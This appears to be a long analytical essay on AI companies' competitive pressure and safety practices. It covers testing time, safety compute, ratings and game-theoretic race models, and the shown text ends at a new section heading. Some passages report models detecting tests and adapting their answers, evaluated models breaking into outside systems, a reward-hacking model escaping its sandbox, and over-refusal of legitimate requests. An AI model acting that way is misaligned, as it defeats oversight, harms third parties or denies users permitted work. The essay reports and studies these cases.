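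Critics of version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) worry about the example it sets. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, written for the research institute GovAI, Williams and Freund worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi asks why anyone else should make a commitment if Anthropic can't. He also calls the new policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments", because Anthropic can change it at any time. He cites Peter Wildeford, who says that voluntary self-regulation has largely failed if Anthropic doesn't meet its own recommendations for the industry at least while it leads.

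There may be a limit to how far exceptions can trigger one another, because OpenAI's conditions require it to stay more protective than the rival it is responding to. If every developer followed that rule, none would let its safeguards fall below those of the least careful one, and the chain would end there. But safeguards could still fall a long way, and the least careful developer would set the pace, which is the outcome Anthropic said it wanted to avoid.

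### What has happened since February 2026

The closest thing so far to a test of this is Zhipu's GLM-5.3, which an American developer rated on a par with Anthropic's restricted Mythos Preview at writing cyberattacks. Anthropic kept its limits in place on the models it released in November, although it could have argued that they no longer achieved much. OpenAI would have had to say so publicly if it had used its own clause to relax its requirements.

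Anthropic has also slowed down without waiting for its rivals. In November, it delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, although version 3.4 didn't require it to. This suggests that dropping the commitment did not end unilateral restraint. But a company with a lead of a few months can withstand a delay that short, so it is weak evidence of what Anthropic would do if safety required a year's delay.

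Competitors have copied each other's safety measures as well as each other's exceptions. After Anthropic promised in September to give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have, OpenAI made the same promise. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi writes that neither company has fully kept the promise, and thinks they are protecting trade secrets. Embedding evaluators is far less of a burden than a long pause, so this example shows that rivals will match a fairly undemanding measure.

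Legal compliance may be an example of copying in the other direction. A California law, SB 53, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Calvin says Anthropic was the first company to write a separate, weaker document for this purpose, with no binding rules on models it uses internally. OpenAI later published its own separate document. It may have copied Anthropic's approach, or both companies may have wanted to limit their legal obligations to what the law requires. Either way, the more ambitious promises remain in the documents that companies can rewrite most freely.

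Outside ratings offer only a baseline because they predate the end of Anthropic's stricter commitment. SaferAI, a French non-profit, lowered Anthropic's grade from 2.2 to 1.9 out of 5 in October 2024, after version 2.0 of the company's safety policy replaced several specific rules with more general ones. In July 2025, SaferAI used a new scale and gave Anthropic 35% and OpenAI 33%, so the stricter commitment earned Anthropic hardly any advantage. The testing organisation METR has since reviewed Anthropic's risk reporting. It questioned the methods but agreed that the current risk was low, according to thezvi.

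Anthropic proposes to solve the problem of stopping alone by making the rules binding on everyone. In June 2026, it proposed that a US agency should be able to block dangerous models, The Decoder reported in *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. The rules would apply to companies that use more than 10 septillion calculations to train a model and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek used just under 10 septillion calculations to train V4-Pro, so the rules might not have applied to it even if an American law could reach DeepSeek. Anthropic proposes reviewing the criteria at least once a year and eventually basing them on what models can do.

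## How much testing and money does safety get?

A company's ability to keep its safety promises depends partly on how much time, staff and computing power it gives to safety. No developer publishes a full safety budget, but outsiders can sometimes learn how long testers had with a model before its release, how many people work on safety, or what share of the company's computing power the safety staff use. They can also count published test results and see which companies let outside evaluators test their models. The available figures cover different things at different companies.

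### Testing time

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut safety testing from months to days. The newspaper's eight sources were OpenAI staff and outside testers, according to Jikguard's *OpenAI used to test its AI models for months* (2025). The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* reports that GPT-4 had six months of testing before its release in 2023, while testers had only days with o3, and that the sources said OpenAI was trying to keep up with Meta, Google and xAI. A current tester quoted in City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* said the company should be getting more cautious, not less.

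OpenAI replied that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly by automating them, and that it still tested thoroughly for catastrophic risks. METR wrote that it had tested o3 before its release in a relatively short time and with only simple agent software.

OpenAI's reply is reasonable for dangers that testers already know how to look for. If a model does something dangerous in a share *p* of its decisions, testers need to watch about

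3 / *p*

decisions for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Anthropic's monitoring of its own agents gives a sense of scale. In August 2026, it blocked about one in 47,000 of the decisions they made, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. Testers would need about 141,000 decisions to catch something that rare. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents running at a time, and they made more than a billion decisions that month, so 130 of them could produce enough in a day.

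Automation helps less with dangers nobody has thought of. One person who tested GPT-4 told the Financial Times that some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing. A company that tested for only a few days would have found them after release, if at all.

Outside evaluators can get little time to test a model before its release. Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests models for deception, received early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 in late January 2026, less than two weeks before the release, according to Anthropic's safety report on the model. Apollo saw no serious misbehaviour, but the model often remarked that it seemed to be in a test. Apollo thought that better experiments would take a long time, so it gave no formal assessment. This is one evaluator and one model, and Anthropic's own staff had longer. But a week of testing now reveals less than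 it used to, because newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers, as OpenAI said of its own models in early December, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI safety*, a news feed.

A company could test each model for longer without releasing models less often, but it would have to test more models at once. The average number in testing is the testing time divided by the time between releases. OpenAI released a leading model every 57 days on average in 2026, so six months of testing would mean about three models in testing at once, and roughly three times the staff and computing that two months would need. The bigger drawback is that customers would get every model months later. Most estimates put Chinese models about six months behind American ones, so if only one company tested for that long, it could lose its lead.

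Anthropic has acknowledged to investors that testing time could shrink further if AI speeds up research. It also told them that it may discover some of a model's abilities only after release, and might then have to withdraw or retrain the model at significant expense, according to The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*.

Preparing a test has also taken longer since the incidents of summer 2026, in which models under evaluation broke into outside computer systems. According to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic now asks organisations that test its unreleased models without the usual hacking safeguards to have the model try to escape the test environment, confirm that each task is solvable, and run a monitor that can stop the test. Anthropic would like them to do the escape testing "at length" before the evaluation begins, so they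 will have less time for the evaluation itself unless Anthropic gives them access earlier.

In September, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to embed outside evaluators in their companies. These evaluators could avoid this rush by following a model throughout its training.

### Computing and staff

Anthropic has published the most specific figures on computing for safety. In one week of July 2026, it used about 6% of its AI research and development computing for safety, and about 12% of the portion that went to AI-driven research. Business Today reports that Anthropic considers these estimates conservative and notes that some safety research depends more on people than on computing.

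The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* puts Anthropic's computing and infrastructure costs for the first half of 2026 at $8.95 billion, of which at least $5.9 billion went to training, research and internal use. If the July week was typical and the 6% applies to the whole $5.9 billion, safety received about $350 million of computing in those six months, or about 4% of Anthropic's computing costs and 2% of its revenue. This estimate is rough because one week is a small sample, and Anthropic chose both the week and the definition of safety work.

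Sources differ on what Anthropic's safety computing covers. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* says it goes to safety monitoring, whereas Business Today says it goes to safety work in general. Anthropic checks every action its internal agents take on its main platform before they carry it out, which must use a fair amount of computing. The definition matters a lot because that monitoring will grow with the number of agents even if Anthropic does no additional research into how to control future models.

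In July 2023, OpenAI made a promise that sounded much larger. It said it would devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, to a new team called Superalignment, which would work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team and moved some of its work to other groups. Leike said his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported that month, citing unnamed people, that the team had never received anything close to the promised 20%.

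The promise was also smaller than it sounded, because it was a fifth of only the computing OpenAI had secured in 2023. Suppose OpenAI's capacity tripled every year, from 1 unit in the first year to 27 in the fourth, for a total of 40. A fifth of the first year's capacity, used for all four years, would be 0.8 units, or 2% of the total. The growth rate is invented, and the share would be higher if "secured" included computing OpenAI had ordered but not yet received. On this estimate, Anthropic's 4% in July 2026 was about twice the share OpenAI promised over the four years.

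Anthropic's largest documented transfer of staff began in early April 2026, when it temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy as part of a company-wide effort to strengthen its security. Some researchers also left model training to work on safeguards, and product teams paused most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old work, and most had met them by early summer, Anthropic says. The company disclosed the transfer only on 31 August, when most of it was over, but it had begun in April and was not a response to the incidents that Anthropic reported in July.

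The 150 engineers were about 3% of the 5,300 people Anthropic employed in September, and a somewhat larger share in April, when the company was smaller. The effort delayed features more than models. Anthropic released Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 while the effort was under way or just ending. But it froze changes to its training environments for about a month because it was producing new ones faster than it could check them. During the freeze, it found problems in more than 10% of the environments it was using.

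Anthropic also says the effort missed third-party evaluations, where the July incidents occurred. Even a large transfer of staff may leave a serious gap if those staff work on the wrong problem, which is one reason headcount and computing are imperfect measures of safety.

### What departing employees say

When Leike left OpenAI, he said it had put "shiny products" ahead of safety. Windows Central connected that complaint with the shorter testing times a year later. The most prominent departure of 2026 was that of Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic on 8 September after three years of pretraining research at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He wrote that both companies were "gambling with our lives", according to State of AI's *Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning That AI Could Kill Us* (2026). He told The Wall Street Journal that Anthropic's safety work was sincere but hard to protect while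 competitors were moving ahead. Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, had resigned in February and wrote in his letter that "the world is in peril".

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed with Coxon the next day. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. According to Davis's *The Technical Problems of AI Safety are Solved*, he believed Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track to" have one. He added that the risk from current models is low.

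None of these people has published figures for staff or computing, and Coxon did not work on safety. But Hubinger's statement is somewhat more credible because he made it weeks before Anthropic's stock-market listing, when the company would have wanted to avoid bad publicity. It also shows that the 6% can't be judged only by comparison with rivals, because if Anthropic has no plan for the problem it considers most serious, nobody knows what share would be enough.

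### What Chinese developers publish and test

Published reports are the easiest part of safety work to count. Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 runs to 186 pages and includes a model more capable than Mythos 5 that the company had not released, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). Chinese developers publish much less. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine Chinese companies released between 2021 and mid-September 2026, and could match published safety results to 31 of them, or 3.6%, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). Only nine of those had results at or before launch. DeepSeek, for example, published safety tests of R1 in Nature in September 2025, eight months after releasing the model.

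The 3.6% figure probably overstates the difference from American companies. The nine companies averaged about 20 releases each per year, so the count must include many small models and variants, which American companies don't always test separately either. For a fairer comparison, SemiAnalysis would have to count only leading models and count American releases the same way. But even if 30 of the 31 results were for major models, most of the companies' major models would probably still have none.

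The companies may also have tested privately, and Chinese law gives them a reason to do so. Since August 2023, companies have had to carry out a security assessment and register with the authorities if they offer the Chinese public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. Under a 2024 technical standard, a company needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks. At least 90% of the sampled answers must be acceptable, and the model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse.

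American companies face no comparable content test before release. But most of the 31 risks concern political content, discrimination, business misconduct and individual rights rather than help with weapons or loss of human control, so a model could pass and still be good at writing cyberattacks. The rules apply to services offered to the public in China, so they do little to protect a company abroad that downloads the weights and runs the model itself.

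In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu, also signed voluntary safety commitments organised by a Chinese industry association. They agreed to test their models before release and to be more open about safety. The SemiAnalysis count suggests that the promise to be more open has had little effect so far.

Smaller companies have less to spend on safety even if they take it seriously. If DeepSeek had a twentieth of Anthropic's headcount, it would have had at most about 265 employees at the end of 2025. The 150 engineers Anthropic moved in April would have been more than half of DeepSeek's staff.

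Open weights partly make up for this. The British and American government institutes tested GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 without help from Zhipu or Moonshot and could take as long as they liked, whereas outside testers at Anthropic depend on the company for access. But testers can download a Chinese model only after its release, when the developer can no longer withdraw it.

### The AI Safety Index

The best-known comparison of safety practices comes from the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that in 2023 called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is explicit about its purpose, which is to counter competitive pressure by making safety practices visible and putting companies' reputations at stake. Twice a year, a panel of experts grades companies in six areas:

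- risk assessment
- current harms
- safety frameworks
- existential safety, meaning plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities
- governance and accountability
- information sharing

Seven reviewers graded nine companies for the July 2026 edition of the AI Safety Index, using public information and the companies' survey answers, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. Anthropic came first with a C+ and 2.66 points out of 4. OpenAI (2.28) and Google DeepMind (2.01) each got a C, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) and Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Meta was fourth, Zhipu fifth and Alibaba sixth. The last three, xAI, DeepSeek and the French company Mistral, failed. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East gives DeepSeek's score as 0.47 and xAI's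 as 0.65. The failing companies come from three continents, and Zhipu finished above xAI, so nationality alone doesn't explain the ranking. The reviewers judged every company's work on existential safety inadequate.

Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not answer the survey, and they took the bottom four places. If answering had nothing to do with rank, the chance of that would be 1 in 126. Not answering may have lowered their scores, or companies that do little on safety may see no reason to answer. Either way, the index partly measures how willing a company is to explain itself to a foreign non-profit. A Chinese company that tests privately for its regulator would get little credit for those tests. Mistral objected that the framework doesn't suit companies that publish their weights.

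The ranking can also change for reasons unrelated to safety. Meta rose from sixth to fourth in the same edition in which reviewers said that Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause. Grades at the top have barely changed, since the top three companies also received a C+ or a C in December 2025, according to Fortune (2025). eWeek points out that the scores don't certify that any particular model behaves safely.

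### When rivals test each other

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own tests for misbehaviour on models that the other already sold, with some of the usual safeguards switched off. Both published their results that August. Anthropic found that OpenAI's o3 behaved as well as its own models or better, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help simulated users with dangerous requests, such as making drugs or weapons. OpenAI found that Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions in a test of whether models make up facts. Its own o3 and o4-mini refused far fewer and got more answers wrong.

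A rival makes a useful tester because it has the expertise and a motive to find faults that a company might overlook in its own product. It also has a motive to choose tests on which its own models do well, so it matters that both companies publish their results. When Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models, the models were already on sale, so the exercise didn't add any testing before release. Weeks before the results came out, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude, accusing OpenAI staff of breaking the terms of service, though it said it would still allow access for safety tests.

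Companies can test a rival's open-weight models without permission. Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* page, for example, lists a study of how Zhipu's GLM-5.3 spreads advanced hacking skills. Anthropic supports export controls on China, so its tests of Chinese rivals deserve the same caution as any company's benchmark of a competitor. But outsiders can repeat its tests of GLM-5.3 because the weights are public.

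### Which kinds of safety customers pay for

Businesses have a financial interest in reliable agents. If a customer pays $1.50 per attempt and $5 to have someone check each result, and the agent succeeds 80% of the time, a finished task costs about $8.13. An agent that succeeded 90% of the time could cost up to $2.31 per attempt, 54% more, without raising the cost of a finished task. Dario Amodei told Fortune that "businesses value trust and reliability" and that Anthropic had found its safety work helped it build models that appeal to them.

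Some work on reliability also prevents more serious harm. Anthropic trained a model on 80 real training environments in which a model could earn a reward by cheating. In simulations, the resulting model broke out of its test environment, attacked other systems and gave advice on biological weapons to satisfy an automated grader. Anthropic ran the experiment itself and deliberately chose the worst environments, and the models it sells did not behave as badly in the cybersecurity simulations. But an agent that fakes passing tests is useless to a programmer, so Anthropic has a commercial reason to fix a flaw that could also harm other people.

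Customers have much less reason to pay when the harm would fall on other people. Suppose a safeguard lowers the chance of an accident by 1 in 10,000, and the accident would cost the customer $1 million and everyone else $99 million. The safeguard is worth $100 to the customer but $10,000 to society. If it costs $1,000, no customer will buy it voluntarily, although it is worth ten times its price to society. Protection against biological weapons, tests for dangerous abilities and research on controlling future models fit this pattern.

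Some of these safeguards make a product worse for honest users. According to Davis, Anthropic admits that its filters sometimes block legitimate work by researchers and security experts, and that verifying these users can take days or weeks. Fable 5's unpopular data-retention rule is similar. Stored data can help a company trace misuse, but a business may see it as another risk to its secrets.

The US Defense Department labelled Anthropic a national security risk and barred it as a supplier after the company refused to lift its restrictions on how the military could use Claude, according to CNA's *Anthropic points to AI dangers, soaring sales in IPO filing*. Amodei counts this dispute, strict biology filters and the delayed release of Mythos among the decisions that show Anthropic's commitment to safety, and thezvi agrees that they cost the company substantially. Yet nearly 12,000 organisations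 now spend at least $100,000 a year with Anthropic, up from fewer than 1,000 a year earlier. The restrictions didn't stop the company from growing, but its growth doesn't show that customers chose it because of them, since many came for its coding agent.

Legal liability could give companies a reason to pay for safeguards that customers won't pay for. If courts made a developer pay for the $99 million of harm to others in the example, the $1,000 safeguard would be well worth buying. But a developer can't pay more than it has, and CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that Anthropic told investors the insurance industry may be unable to cover a catastrophic AI accident. Liability would therefore work best for accidents large enough to hurt a company but too small to bankrupt it.

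## What do models and experiments say about racing and safety?

Company records can't show what Anthropic, OpenAI and their rivals would have done with fewer competitors or a more dangerous technology. Game theorists study that question with simplified models of races, changing one feature at a time. In most of these models, competition makes developers less careful, but the results differ on whether rivals can stop racing unless a government makes them.

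### A race with one winner

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, wrote the model that later authors usually start from. Several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a skill *c* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (every precaution). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest value of

*c* − *s*

wins. Only the winner's precautions matter after that, and the risk of disaster is 1 − *s*. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 1, a team thinks losing the race is as bad as a disaster.

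Suppose team A has skill 0.8, team B has skill 0.6, both know this, and enmity is 1. If A took every precaution, B could win with any safety level below 0.8, so A has to cut its own. B can then cut further, and this continues until B has no precautions left to drop. A can still win at that point with a safety level just under 0.2, the difference in skill, but the risk of disaster is then about 80%. With enmity of 0.5, A could keep a safety level of 0.4, because B would rather lose to a fairly careful A than win by being reckless. With enmity of 0.2 or less, A could take every precaution.

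Now suppose the teams know nothing about anyone's skill, including their own, except that it is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. If a team raises its safety level by one percentage point, its victory is worth a point more, and it wins half the time, so it gains half a point. It also loses about one race in a hundred that it would have won, which costs *s* points. The two effects balance at *s* = 0.5. Repeating both calculations for more teams, with enmity still at 1, gives these average risks of disaster:

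| Number of teams | Nobody knows any team's skill | Everyone knows every team's skill |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 67% |
| 3 | 67% | 75% |
| 5 | 80% | 83% |

These examples fit the general results of *Racing to the precipice*. According to its abstract, extra teams and extra enmity can increase the danger, especially if taking risks matters more than skill. More information about rivals also increases it, a result called surprising in the abstract. When two teams learn that they are close in capability, each gives up nearly all its precautions. Teams that learn they are unequal are more careful, but not by enough to make up for that.

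EA Forum's *AI race* points out that the model covers any technology in which the first developer gets most of the benefit and can speed up by taking less care. Today's market for AI agents is not much like that. Second place is worth a lot because many American firms pay both Anthropic and OpenAI. The companies also keep releasing new models and can change their precautions each time. The model counts only the winner's risk, although a Chinese or American developer that came second could still cause a disaster.

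### Two firms that can change speed

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that react to each other. At every moment, each firm picks a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing), and its capability is the sum of its past progress. A safety threshold represents how much capability safety research and public institutions can handle, and it rises at a steady speed *g* between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster could happen at any time and would permanently end both firms' profits. Before a disaster, a firm's profit rises with its own capability at a rate *α* and falls with its rival's at a smaller rate *β*.

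Two firms that start level with the threshold can race, or they can pace, which here means advancing exactly as fast as safety does. If the disaster rate above the threshold is a constant *λ* and the firms discount future profits at a rate *r*, then for each dollar of starting profit, pacing forever is worth

1 / (*r* − *g*(*α* − *β*))

and racing forever is worth

1 / (*r* − (*α* − *β*) + *λ*).

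One of Fudenberg and Koh's own examples has *α* = 2, *β* = 1, *r* = 3 and *g* = 0.5, with a risk of disaster equivalent to a constant rate of 0.9. Pacing is then worth 0.400 and racing 0.345. (The unit of time is arbitrary, so only the comparison means anything.)

Both firms may race even though both would be better off pacing. If both slow from full speed to half speed, each loses growth of 1.0 from its own capability and gets back 0.5 because its rival has slowed too, so slowing together is worthwhile when the disaster rate is above 0.5. A firm whose rival races regardless gets nothing back, so slowing alone is worthwhile only when the rate is above 1.0. In general, the cutoff is (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) for slowing together and (1 − *g*)*α* for slowing alone.

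| Disaster rate in the example | What rivals can settle into |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Racing; permanent pacing isn't stable |
| 0.5 to 1.0 | Either racing or pacing, depending on what each expects of the other |
| Above 1.0 | Pacing; racing at every stage isn't stable |

In the middle range, two firms with the same technology and the same fears could end up either racing or pacing. They can pace without government, but only if each believes the other will respond.

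### Why the leader would wait

Real competitors are rarely equally advanced. In the pacing equilibrium, a firm that is behind always races until it catches up. The leader decides how far above the safety threshold to go, then stops until either safety or its rival reaches it. If the leader is on the threshold, it advances only as fast as safety improves while the follower closes the gap. Once the firms are level and safety has caught up, both advance at that speed.

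In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leader gives up its valuable lead if it expects the follower to stop racing once it draws level, and otherwise it races. They take a leader on the threshold with a small lead of 0.1. If the leader slows and the follower then keeps pace with it, the leader's profits are about 0.370 for each dollar of starting profit. They are 0.345 if the leader races from the start, and 0.340 if it slows but the follower keeps racing after drawing level.

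The follower also has a reason to race at first. If it moved slowly, the leader would have to wait longer and might decide not to wait.

Pacing fails if safety is too far behind. While firms wait above the threshold, their existing models continue to pose a risk and the firms lose growth. In the example with a constant disaster rate of 0.9, two equally advanced firms would wait only if safety could catch up within about 0.12 units of time. Otherwise, they would race forever. Fudenberg and Koh also find that faster safety progress, greater danger and more patient firms all favour pacing. But when the risk rises in proportion to the distance above the threshold, a race is still possible even if safety progresses at close to the firms' top speed.

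A rough calculation suggests that the disaster rate would have to be very high for profit alone to hold two AI companies back. The lower cutoff for that rate equals the profit growth that both firms give up by pacing. If pacing reduced Anthropic's and OpenAI's growth by ten percentage points a year, a disaster that ended their business would have to be about 10% likely each year. Evan Hubinger's estimate of a chance above 10% that AI kills everyone within a decade comes to a little over 1% a year if spread evenly. A smaller accident could also close a company, so the relevant risk is higher than Hubinger's. But it would have to be several times higher, or the lost growth much smaller, for profit alone to make the companies pace. The model assumes that firms care only about their own profits, and Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier if firms also cared about harm to others.

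The model's assumption of two equal firms fits the industry worst. Two American leaders might coordinate their pace, only for Google, Meta or a Chinese developer to undermine the arrangement by not joining, but the model has no third firm. Its follower can also advance as fast as the leader, whereas Chinese companies have less computing power. The model assumes that both firms know exactly how dangerous each level of capability is and where the safety threshold lies, but actual companies disagree about the danger, and nobody can measure the threshold.

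### What rivals can see of each other

Companies test and use new models internally before they release them. To study this, Fudenberg and Koh assume that a firm sees its rival's capability only after a fixed delay. A firm that has promised to develop more slowly can then race in secret during that delay. Its rival starts racing once it finds out, but never catches up because both firms have the same top speed.

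In the same example, pacing can survive a delay of up to about 0.61 units of time when the disaster rate is 0.9, but only 0.09 when the rate is 0.6. Pacing survives any delay at rates above 1.0 and fails even without a delay at rates below 0.5. So secrecy matters most when the danger is moderate, because the firms then have barely enough reason to hold back.

Armstrong and colleagues found that information makes a race more dangerous, but the teams in their model can do less with it. They choose a safety level once, so a team that learns its rival is close can only cut its precautions. Fudenberg and Koh's firms watch each other continually and can respond when a rival speeds up. The threat of that response deters both from speeding up.

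Anthropic and OpenAI watch and respond to each other, which makes the newer model more realistic here. But the older result may still apply to some kinds of information. For example, OpenAI's "code red" was a response to a rival taking the lead. An outside evaluator would support pacing by confirming that a company is keeping to an agreed speed, but could undermine it by also revealing that a rival was about to overtake. This is an inference from comparing the two papers, neither of which separates these two kinds of disclosure.

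Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded evaluators such as METR could shorten the delay. Chinese developers' open weights don't replace such evaluators, because they show what a company has released, not what it is training.

### If the rival will not stop

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, makes a different assumption about the rival and reaches a bleaker conclusion. In his model, two players decide when to deploy artificial general intelligence (AI that can do all human cognitive tasks). The first to deploy gains a dominant position, the other gets almost nothing, and a disaster would hurt both equally.

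Suppose, with invented numbers, that the prize is worth 10 and there is a 20% chance of a disaster that destroys the prize and causes each player a loss of *D*, whoever deploys. Deploying first is worth 8 − 0.2*D*, and waiting while the rival deploys is worth −0.2*D*. Deploying is better by 8 whatever the size of *D*, because the expected loss from the disaster is the same either way. If *D* is 100, a player expects to lose 12 by deploying and 20 by waiting, so both rush to deploy even though they expect to end up worse off. Tan calls the conditions in which this happens the "suicide region", and it grows as the disaster gets worse.

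Greater danger encourages restraint in Fudenberg and Koh's model but not in Tan's, mainly because Tan's player assumes the rival will deploy anyway, so waiting prevents nothing. Fudenberg and Koh's firm can cause its rival to wait by waiting itself. Tan contrasts his work with a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which players choose before the race begins. In that model, mutual restraint can last if the losses from a disaster would exceed what the first mover stands to gain.

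OpenAI's matching promise on embedded evaluators suggests that Anthropic's restraint can influence it, at least when restraint requires little sacrifice. Tan's model of a race for a single prize also poorly describes the current business, in which both companies earn tens of billions of dollars a year. It might fit better if self-improving AI gave its owner a lasting lead. The model also treats all rivals alike, but Anthropic and OpenAI might worry more about a Chinese developer gaining that lead than about each other doing so.

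Tan's remedies follow from his assumptions. Legal liability would impose a cost on the player that deploys an unsafe system but not on its rival, so the cost would no longer cancel out. He concedes that nobody could collect damages after an extinction, but thinks the threat of liability would still deter developers beforehand. Sharing the winner's prize would reduce the fear of coming second.

### Three reasons to hurry

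Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, asks how much each motive adds to a race. The paper models three identical laboratories during a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate the engineering behind machine learning and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory chooses what share of its computing power to spend on making models more capable, while 5% always goes to safety research. Safety researchers learn more if the period lasts longer, so a month of delay usually reduces the total danger.

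A laboratory slows down until one more month would reduce the danger by too little to be worth it. With *N* laboratories, the smallest reduction that would persuade one of them to accept another month is

*Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*,

where *r* is the monthly discount rate, *π* is the share of the industry's final value that goes to the winner as a prize, and *κ* measures how much a head start improves the chance of winning it. With Gan's numbers (*N* = 3, *r* = 0.25%, *κ* = 0.075 and *π* = 0.5), the total is about 8.3% a month, in three parts:

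- Discounting contributes 0.25 points, because a laboratory prefers to have its money sooner.
- Harm imposed on others contributes 0.5 points, because a laboratory counts only a third of the danger that its own speed creates.
- The contest for the prize contributes 7.5 points.

If a single rule set the same research share for all three laboratories, none could gain a head start, and the rule would take all the danger into account. Discounting would be the only remaining reason to avoid delay. The laboratories together would accept a month of delay to reduce the danger by just 0.25%.

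| Situation | Computing spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three laboratories race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Each counts all the danger it creates, but the contest remains | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| The contest disappears, but each still ignores harm to others | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| One rule for all three | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

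Gan doesn't give the 37 months, but it follows from his formula for the length of the takeoff.

In this model, the share of racing caused by the contest depends on which motive is removed first. Removing the contest first lowers the risk from 75% to 12%, which closes 91% of the gap to the risk under the common rule. Removing it after the harm to others closes only 39% of the gap. The average is 65%. The motives multiply each other, because a laboratory that ignores two thirds of the danger is more tempted by every advantage of speed. With a 25% risk at full speed, the contest's average share falls to 44%, and harm to others becomes the bigger factor.

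Gan calls his numbers an illustrative scenario. The 18 months and the 75% come from an example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and he adjusts the strength of the contest until the laboratories spend the 50% he assumes. The contest's large role is partly built in, because he attributes to it whatever speed the other two motives can't explain. The method also fails if the risk at full speed is below about 12%, because then no strength of contest makes 50% a stable choice. In the surveys Gan cites, AI researchers' median estimates of the risk are 5% to 10%, although those estimates don't assume a full-speed takeoff.

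Some of the set-up is reasonable for the American companies. His 5% for safety is close to the rough estimate that Anthropic uses 4% of its computing for safety. His contest also gives every laboratory something besides the prize, and a year's head start over two evenly matched rivals raises the chance of winning only from 33% to 55%. But he assumes that customers bring in no money during the takeoff, which fits these companies poorly. Anthropic gets most of its revenue from its newest models, so cutting research to 0.06% would cost it far more than he allows for.

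The calculation leaves out Chinese companies. If Gan's contest model applied to them, a Chinese laboratory six months behind two evenly matched rivals would still have about a 24% chance of winning. That would make it a serious competitor, so the common rule would have to include it.

### One company's restraint, and the White House accord

In Gan's model, one laboratory slowing down alone reduces the risk of catastrophe much less than a common rule for all three. If one laboratory cuts its research to 0.06%, the other two cut theirs only from 50% to 35%. The risk falls from 75% to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction under the common rule.

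Gan applies the same reasoning to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the voluntary agreement on controls and audits that six American companies signed in September 2026. Since the accord doesn't limit the pace of development, it leaves the reasons to race unchanged. Audits might make companies spend more on safety, so he also tries raising every laboratory's safety share from 5% to 25%. The risk falls to 53.6%, but the laboratories respond by raising capability research from 50% to 75% of their computing. With the same safety share and a common rule on speed, the risk would be 4.1%.

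Gan may underrate the accord because the laboratories in his model choose one research share and keep it throughout. They can't watch each other and respond, which is how the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model pace themselves. Auditors could in principle tell companies what their rivals are doing, but the accord doesn't require companies to publish audit results, so a rival might learn little from them.

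Gan also considers an ideal kind of open source, in which every laboratory immediately publishes everything it discovers about making models more capable. No laboratory could then get ahead, and each would share all the danger its research created, so they would slow to the pace they would keep under the common rule. DeepSeek and Moonshot, by contrast, publish finished models after a delay and keep much of the work behind them private, so they still have good reason to compete over the next model.

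### Dividing the industry among more firms

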